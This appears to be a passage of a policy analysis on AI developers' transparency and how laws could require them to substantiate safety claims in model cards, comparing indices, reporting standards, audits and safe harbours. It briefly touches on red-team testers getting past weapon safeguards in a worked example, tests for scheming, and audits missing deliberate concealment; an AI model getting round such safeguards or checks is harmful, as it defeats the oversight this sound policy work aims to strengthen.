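*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and looked up the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report.

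The index's average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. This edition still appeared to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it.

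The drop of 17 points probably overstates the change, because the researchers revised the indicators for the first time and added companies they had never scored. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the same caution about the comparison. Mistral lost 37 points, but it was also one of the six companies without a report of its own. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

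Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer can't tell whether the answers were in a model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

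A low score on the index is weak evidence of unsupported claims, because a company can lose points for not disclosing its energy use without having claimed anything. Scores also depend heavily on what the scorers look for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to judge how completely developers documented 50 models, with extra weight on safety topics. It scored xAI at about 80%, among the best, in the same month that the index ranked the company joint last.

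### How well reports describe dangerous-capability tests

A substantiation case would depend on particular tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. They compared each chemical or biological test with STREAM, the reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write.

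Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met for at least one test in one of the reports, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusion.

Two of the omissions could change how a reader understands the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when the model had to pick one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, ran a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement, but SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the report came out.

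Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, a reader deciding whether to believe a reassuring claim about biological risk would want to know the result.

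These reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether the standard has helped. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on reports from 2026.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest count that year, covers AI tests in general and includes more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to reproduce the result, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same test, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The study relies on a shared database, which may be missing settings that appear in developers' own documents.

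A reader also needs to know why a result is reassuring. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay posted on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that developers usually don't explain why their models' scores on biological and cyber tests, which are often strong, indicate safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more favorable, praising Anthropic's elicitation in tests for autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI's use of external testers. A developer can test well and still explain the results poorly, so the two assessments are compatible.

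Even a well-described test supports a claim only about the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the document. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict or might discourage benchmarking. Under an order like Workado's, a developer that changed its model would have to consider whether the old tests still applied before repeating a claim.

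### Before and after SB 53

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which covers safety frameworks, is the nearest thing to a systematic study of change over this period. It traces 710 commitments through the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, developers did not tell readers, in their own accounts of the revision, what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

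An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, reviewed about a third of the entries individually. No second person independently coded the entries. The percentages exclude Anthropic's recent revisions of its main framework because the company publishes a marked-up copy showing every change.

Unannounced changes to a developer's framework matter for model cards because the framework defines the terms the cards use. If a developer raises the threshold for "High" risk, the claim "this model does not reach High" becomes easier to support, and a reader who missed the revision won't notice.

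Anthropic has a separate compliance framework whose promises about revisions closely follow SB 53's wording. Zhu found that the framework lists the changes made across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers therefore can't check the company's descriptions of the changes.

The best available comparison of model cards is between two from one OpenAI product line. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that its coding model GPT-5-Codex "does not reach our threshold for High capability in the Cyber domain". In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described that model as the first launch the company was "treating as" High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. Comparing the cards' lengths would be misleading, because the earlier one refers readers to the main GPT-5 card for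 biological testing and safeguards.

The two cards give no sign that SB 53 made OpenAI more guarded, although two cards from one company can't establish much. OpenAI was already hedging in the September card, before the law applied, when it said it was "treating" GPT-5-Codex as High risk in biology and chemistry. In the February card, it still stated flatly that GPT-5.3-Codex "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The newer model was also a better programmer, which is reason enough for OpenAI to have moved from a flat denial to a hedge about cyber risk.

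### What each phrase commits a developer to

Developers' standard phrases about risk sound similar but would need quite different evidence under a substantiation duty.

| Wording | What the developer asserts | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not reach High" | The model is below a threshold in the developer's framework | Tests with strong elicitation, compared with the definition of "High" |
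| "Treated as High" | The developer applied the safeguards it reserves for that level | Records of those safeguards |
| "Hits High" | The model has reached the threshold | Test results that demonstrate the capability |
| "Cannot rule out High" | The evidence leaves the question open | Enough testing to show that the developer looked |
| "Low risk" | The remaining danger is small by some standard | Tests, plus a defined meaning of "low" |

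A developer that describes a model as "treated as High" is saying very little about the model and much more about its own conduct. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted on the day GPT-5.3-Codex launched, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". To support the card, OpenAI would need to show that it had put the safeguards in place, while the post would require evidence that the model had actually reached the threshold.

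"Cannot rule out" is almost unfalsifiable, because it is true even of a developer that has run no tests. Readers will still assume that the developer investigated, so the reasoning in *Omnicare* also applies.

A claim of "low risk" can be tested only as precisely as the framework defines "low". The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

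Companies also make claims about their procedures. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the company told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process". OpenAI could prove this from its own records, even if outside experts considered the process inadequate.

A lawyer would prefer the phrases that describe the company's conduct or its uncertainty, because they are the easiest to defend. A careful scientist might choose them too, since current tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether legal risk influenced it.

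### Late and missing model cards

In 2025, several developers released important models without a model card or published the card only later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, about three weeks before it published a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

All three companies have since published cards for newer models. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1. The Gemini 3 documentation has sections on training data and safety tests, and the Grok 4.1 documentation concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.3-Codex card 5 February 2026, the day the model launched. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish their reports by the time of release, so a delay like Google's could violate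 the law.

Some image and video generators still have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper about child sexual abuse material, checked 14 popular generators. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card, and only OpenAI's two Sora models had cards with sections on child safety and abuse material. The paper warns that generators without a card may still have safeguards. These products may also fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

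### Why information is missing

Mamirov and colleagues attribute poor documentation to the cost of producing it, fear of helping competitors, the rush to release, poor coordination between teams and weak accountability. They don't test these explanations against each other, but the type of information missing is some evidence of which ones apply.

Legal risk is a good explanation for developers' silence about training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if complying would expose it to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. Anthropic, for example, settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Developers in this position fear that a true statement will be used against them, whereas a substantiation duty makes them fear being unable to prove a statement they want to make.

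Competition is a plausible reason for developers to conceal computing power and training methods, but any rival can look up the number of questions in a published benchmark, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit it.

The risk of misuse could justify withholding questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues think developers could usually publish a redacted example instead, as OpenAI has done. Outside evaluators also withhold material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information and let it publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Neither misuse risk nor evaluators' own omissions explain why Google left out expert scores that outsiders were able to find.

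Cost matters most when the developer has not yet done the work, such as a large trial with volunteers. Writing up tests it has already run should cost much less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that further reports would cost relatively little for companies that already produce model cards, but does not analyse those costs.

Haste is a more likely explanation than deliberate concealment for the gaps in dangerous-capability reports. McCaslin and colleagues point out that staff often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, on commercial schedules. The gaps Reed and colleagues found also differ between companies, and would probably be more consistent if the companies were hiding bad news. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence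 intervals.

Developers also get little reward for disclosing more. Chae and colleagues studied 500 popular open-weight models and found almost no relation between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and governance. Coverage was more closely related to who developed the model. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large companies in the middle of their index want to avoid a very low score but gain nothing from a high one. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more under the same American laws, but IBM may have more reason to because it sells mainly to other businesses.

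Developers seem to leave out details of dangerous-capability tests more because of haste and weak demand than because they fear liability. That could change if a substantiation duty applied to model cards, because the missing details are often the ones a regulator would ask for.

### No clear case of a claim withheld for lack of proof

None of these studies, cards or statements shows a developer withholding a claim for lack of evidence. They also don't contain anything like Royal Bank of Canada's statement that a new law had restricted what the bank could report.

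OpenAI has come close twice. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding the benchmark flawed, and so gave up a type of claim because the evidence was poor. But its reasons were scientific, and it published them. OpenAI also said that GPT-5-Codex was below the High threshold for cybersecurity, but did not say this of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests may no longer have been able to support the claim, but Altman's post suggests that OpenAI left it out because it believed the claim was no longer true.

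The lack of an admission is weak evidence that developers never remove claims because their tests were inadequate. The published card doesn't show what a developer cut from the draft, and the developer has no reason to announce that its tests fell short. A regulator could demand earlier drafts to see what was removed, but the lawyers' comments explaining why would be much harder to obtain because legal advice is usually confidential.

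## Legal designs that encourage tested claims

If a legislature wants developers to test their claims instead of deleting them, developers need to know what kind of test will protect them. Researchers and government bodies have published several candidate methods since 2025. Most explain how to run or report a test, and none sets a score that would prove a model safe.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

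STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all. McCaslin and colleagues divide them into six groups:

- the threat: which capability the test measures, what score would show that the model has or lacks it, and a sample question
- the test: how many questions it has, who wrote and checked the answers, and how people or software graded the replies
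- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's best performance
- the results: typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions
- the comparison: how people did on the test, or why a human comparison would not be suitable
- the interpretation: what the developer concluded, what result would have overturned that conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

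Graders award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and they ignore information that appears only in another document.

The criterion about scores is especially useful for a substantiation duty. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would call for more testing. After registering this threshold, the developer couldn't quietly raise it if its model scored 65%.

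STREAM grades only the reporting of tests, so a high grade would not show that a safety claim is true. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed. The first version is also designed for benchmarks, not for attacks by skilled testers or trials with volunteers.

### Two kinds of card

Evaluation Cards and EvalCards are separate projects that cover AI tests in general. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, is a website that gathers published results and flags what is missing. For each result, it shows who reported it, whether the settings needed to repeat it are available, how much documentation the test has, and whether other organisations got a different score. For example, GPT-5's scores on one set of maths problems range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Such comparisons are rare, because only one organisation has reported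 results for 98.2% of model-test pairs.

Reuel and colleagues admit that complete documentation does not show that a test was rigorous. They award no grades or pass marks, and they warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test. A law that accepted a complete card as proof would encourage safetywashing.

EvalCards are short forms that developers would fill in themselves to report AI test results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, designed the form after reviewing 68 papers on how people report AI tests. Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, lists 11 capability results but no safety results or outside risk assessment, so a reader can see the gap at once. They also propose that each developer publish a procedure for challenging its claims, with a named team, criteria for reviewing complaints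 and deadlines for replying. Confirmed complaints should lead to a correction or more testing.

### Government guidance on running benchmarks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's statistics report, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 frontier models to show how testers can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely.

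The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has built on the draft guide. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It also advises them to check whether the questions may have leaked into training data, compare automatic grading with human judgement, and record every prompt change and its effect on the score. Testers should score all models by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

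This guidance would help a court assess a coding score but would be of little help with a claim about safeguards. The Network excludes attacks on safeguards, simple refusal tests and trials of whether a model helps people do a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

### Four levels of audit

An auditor can check whether a developer ran its tests as described. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

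| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model, through an interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
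| 3. High | Years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at level 1 might conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Auditors would rerun some of the developer's own tests only at level 2 and above, where they could notice if the developer had published only the flattering results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and they described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that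 assess AI models and would gain business if audits became common.

### A safe harbour for a named method

Under a safe harbour, a regulator names an adequate test for a type of claim. It can't then penalise a developer that ran the test properly and reported the result accurately. Developers may use other tests but must defend them in the ordinary way. Canada's Bill C-59, by contrast, made a recognised methodology compulsory without naming one.

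This design should discourage fewer true claims than the others, because a developer can know before publishing that its evidence is good enough. The 1995 safe harbour for company forecasts is an encouraging precedent, although companies qualified for it by giving warnings rather than running tests.

The effect on false claims depends on how well the named test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose 10 models in every 100 are unsafe, every developer runs the test, and those whose models pass publish a safety claim that the regulator has promised not to punish. The test passes 95% of the safe models. If it also passes 40% of the unsafe ones, about 4.5% of the protected claims will be false. If it passes 90% of the unsafe ones, about 9.5% will be false, close to the 10% that would be false if every developer published a safety claim without testing.

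Small developers gain if the named test is cheap and automatic, because they no longer need a lawyer to guess what a court will require. If the test is a large trial with volunteers, only big companies can afford the protection, so they may lobby for such a test.

A developer could exploit the rule by training its model on similar questions, repeating the test until the model passes, or making a claim much broader than the result. The regulator can limit this by requiring a record of every run and protecting only a statement of the result. It should also withdraw protection from a developer that omits contrary evidence it holds.

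Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers and auditors who test models in good faith. More outside testing would make false claims easier to catch, whatever rule developers face.

### A due diligence defence

Under a due diligence defence, a developer whose evidence turns out to be inadequate avoids a fine if it can show that it took reasonable care. The regulator does not specify a test. Canada already offers this defence to companies that make unproven claims about a product's performance.

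The defence suits claims that have no standard test. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. A developer that had followed a recognised procedure like this could offer that as evidence in court, even if its test was new.

A developer that guessed would have no defence, so the rule still discourages untested claims. Careful developers would sometimes publish false claims, so the regulator should be able to order a correction without a fine. The defence should lead developers to keep some true claims they would otherwise delete, but fewer than under a safe harbour, because a developer learns whether it was careful enough only after a dispute. That uncertainty is hardest on small companies, which can least afford a dispute,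 though a court might expect less elaborate testing from them.

A company could game the defence by hiring a friendly expert to approve a weak test and keeping its own scientists' objections out of the record. STREAM's criterion about disagreements would help, since a developer that had to disclose notable objections would find it harder to present a disputed test as careful work.

### Publishing the method and limits with every claim

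A legislature could let developers make any claim they can support, provided they publish how they tested it and what the test left out. Developers could put these details on a form like an EvalCard and link to it beside the claim in the launch post.

Outsiders can catch a false claim in a published form only if they read and understand it. Publication therefore works better for a coding score, which rivals and customers will check, than for a biological test, which few people can assess. A developer would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

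The rule takes little work to follow if the developer has already done the test, so it shouldn't scare many developers away from true claims. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Some developers would still drop a claim because the limits would look embarrassing beside it.

A developer could comply by running ten tests and describing only the best one, in full detail. The form should therefore include questions about how many tests of the same capability the developer ran and what the other results were. A company could also hide an important limit among thirty trivial ones, so the regulator might require companies to state the most important limit in the claim itself.

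### More proof for more dangerous claims

The FTC already considers how much harm a false claim would do, but only after the developer has published. A statute could set the required levels of proof in advance. A developer might need only its own records for a coding score, but an outside review for a claim about medical answers and a level 2 audit for a claim about weapons.

Such a rule concentrates the effort on the false claims that could hurt the most people, and it spares a small company that makes a coding assistant. It also treats reassurances and warnings differently. People may die if a developer wrongly says that its model can't help with weapons, whereas customers may lose some useful answers if it wrongly says that the model might help, so the developer should need much less evidence for the warning.

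The rule could stop developers from publishing true safety claims. Developers earn little from statements about biological weapons and would face the most expensive proof for them. If the statute required a level 4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out, no developer could make such a claim. Even the strictest requirement must therefore be one developers can meet, and developers should be free to report a smaller test as long as they draw no general conclusion from it.

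Developers would try to move claims into a less demanding category, for example by advertising "responsible chemistry assistance" instead of mentioning weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues faced a similar problem with their proposed rules for conference papers, and they decided to cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever it concludes. A statute could likewise base the required level of proof on what was tested, so that rewording an advertisement would not change it.

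### Filing sensitive evidence with a regulator

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A developer could file it confidentially with a regulator before publishing the claim, and state publicly that the filing exists. The filing date would also show whether the developer had the evidence before making the claim.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would allow confidential review only when publishing the evidence is unsafe, and would let reviewers overrule an author who asks for more secrecy than necessary.

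Confidential filing should let developers publish true claims that they now withhold for security reasons. It won't help developers who fear the regulator more than a leak, since they would be giving their weakest tests to the body that can fine them. Its effect on false claims depends on whether the regulator has experts who can judge the files. The FTC often lacked such experts when it collected advertisers' evidence in the 1970s.

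Filing existing records costs a small company little, but securing secret material can be expensive. A regulator's archive of dangerous answers would also attract spies and thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material at the company's offices, and a regulator's experts could do the same.

A developer might hide a bad result in thousands of pages of filings, or advertise that its evidence is "on file with the government" as if that were approval. The regulator could require a short summary that lists every unfavourable result, and ban developers from suggesting that it has endorsed their claims.

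### An audit before publication

The strictest design would forbid developers from publishing a claim until an independent auditor had confirmed it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but developers there can publish claims before an auditor checks them.

An auditor who reruns the tests could stop many false claims before anyone relies on them. But an audit can confirm only what the test shows, so rerunning a poor test would still give a poor result. Audits would also delay many true claims or keep them from being published, because an audit takes weeks or months and developers often release models on tight schedules.

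Audit costs would burden small companies far more than large ones. A level 1 audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15% to 30% for a start-up that earns $2 million. A start-up could avoid this cost only by not making claims that require an audit, so this design would be a poor choice for ordinary coding scores.

Developers could shop around for a lenient auditor or limit the audit to their safest product. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from companies paying their own auditors. They also say auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

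### The six designs compared

No country appears to have tried these designs on model cards, so the table gives predictions, not results.

| Design | False claims | True claims withheld | Cost to small developers | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for a named method | Fewer if the test is good, but a bad test protects them | Fewest | Low if the test is cheap | Train for the test |
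| Due diligence defence | Fewer guesses, though careful mistakes remain | Fewer, but some doubt remains | Moderate, and high in a dispute | Build a file that looks careful |
| Method and limits with every claim | Easier to catch if experts read the details | Few | Low | Describe only the best test |
| Proof scaled to harm | Fewest among dangerous claims | Many safety claims, few others | Low for ordinary products | Reword the claim to reach a cheaper category |
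| Confidential filing | Fewer if the regulator has experts | Fewer where secrecy was the obstacle | Low to moderate | Hide bad results in a huge file |
| Audit before publication | Fewest overall | Many, through cost and delay | Very high | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow audit |

### Will a named method go out of date?

Critics of a safe harbour can point to SWE-bench Verified and its replacement, two coding tests that OpenAI gave up on after auditing them. If a regulator had named either test, companies would have trained their models to pass it, and the law would have protected claims based on increasingly meaningless scores.

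One reply is to make approvals expire. A regulator could approve a test for six months and protect only claims that state which edition the developer used. After six months, the developer would have to retest or mark the claim as out of date. Brundage and colleagues go further and want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for instance when the developer changes the model.

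A regulator can easily end its approval of a test, but needs much longer to replace the test. NIST (2026) allowed 60 days just for public comments on its AI 200-2 draft, as it had for AI 800-2. The Network's guidance of July 2026 still cited the January draft of AI 800-2. On a six-month schedule, a regulator would have to start each edition almost as soon as it issued the previous one. If it fell behind, developers would again face a vague standard and might delete their claims.

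The regulator could avoid much of this delay by writing the test procedure into the rule but not the questions. The rule would require private questions, strong elicitation and a record of every run. A testing institute could then replace the questions without a new round of public comments. NIST has begun a similar program. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will test models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

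Keeping test questions hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on the same style of question. In tests of safeguards, such training makes the model safer against known types of attack but may not protect it against new ones. The test procedure should therefore include skilled people who can choose their own methods, although their results will vary more from one test to the next.

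The objection is a very good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute. It is much weaker against a test procedure that is issued with a date and whose questions change, but only if the regulator has enough expert staff to keep the questions fresh and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Regular revisions cannot guarantee the second condition.

### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a developer wants to say that its "safeguards block nearly all attempts to obtain weapon instructions". It tested version 4.1 of its model with 3,000 direct requests, and the safeguards blocked 2,985 (99.5%). Ten skilled testers then spent 40 hours each trying to get past the safeguards, and two succeeded.

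The original sentence leaves out who made the attempts and how hard they tried. Each legal design would permit a different version of it. The safe harbour version assumes that a regulator has named a refusal test.

| Design | Wording it would permit |
|---|---|
| Safe harbour | "Version 4.1 blocked 99.5% of requests in the approved refusal test, 2026 edition. Two of ten skilled testers got past its safeguards in a separate test." |
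| Due diligence defence | "We believe version 4.1 blocks most direct requests for weapon instructions, but skilled attackers can get past its safeguards." |
| Method and limits | "Version 4.1 blocked 2,985 of 3,000 direct requests (95% interval: 99.2% to 99.7%). Our staff wrote them in English and did not disguise them. Two of ten skilled testers got past the safeguards within 40 hours." |
| Proof scaled to harm | "Two of ten skilled testers obtained weapon instructions from version 4.1 within 40 hours. This test was too small to show how often attackers would succeed." |
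| Confidential filing | "Version 4.1 blocked 99.5% of our direct requests, but two of ten skilled testers got past its safeguards. We filed the full evidence with the regulator on 3 March. The regulator has not endorsed this claim." |
| Audit before publication | "An independent auditor repeated our test of direct requests and confirmed that version 4.1 blocked 99.5%. It also confirmed that two of ten skilled testers got past the safeguards. These findings apply only to version 4.1 with its current filters." |

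Only the due diligence version states a general conclusion, and the developer would need records explaining why it thought that conclusion was reasonable. The version for proof scaled to harm omits the 99.5% figure because direct requests are weak evidence about a determined attacker. Ten testers are also too few to establish a success rate. Even if they were typical of real attackers, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%.

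A company building a chatbot on this model would learn from any of the six versions that it may need its own filter. If the two successful testers had failed hundreds of times first, the original sentence could be literally true and still lead the company to think it doesn't need one.
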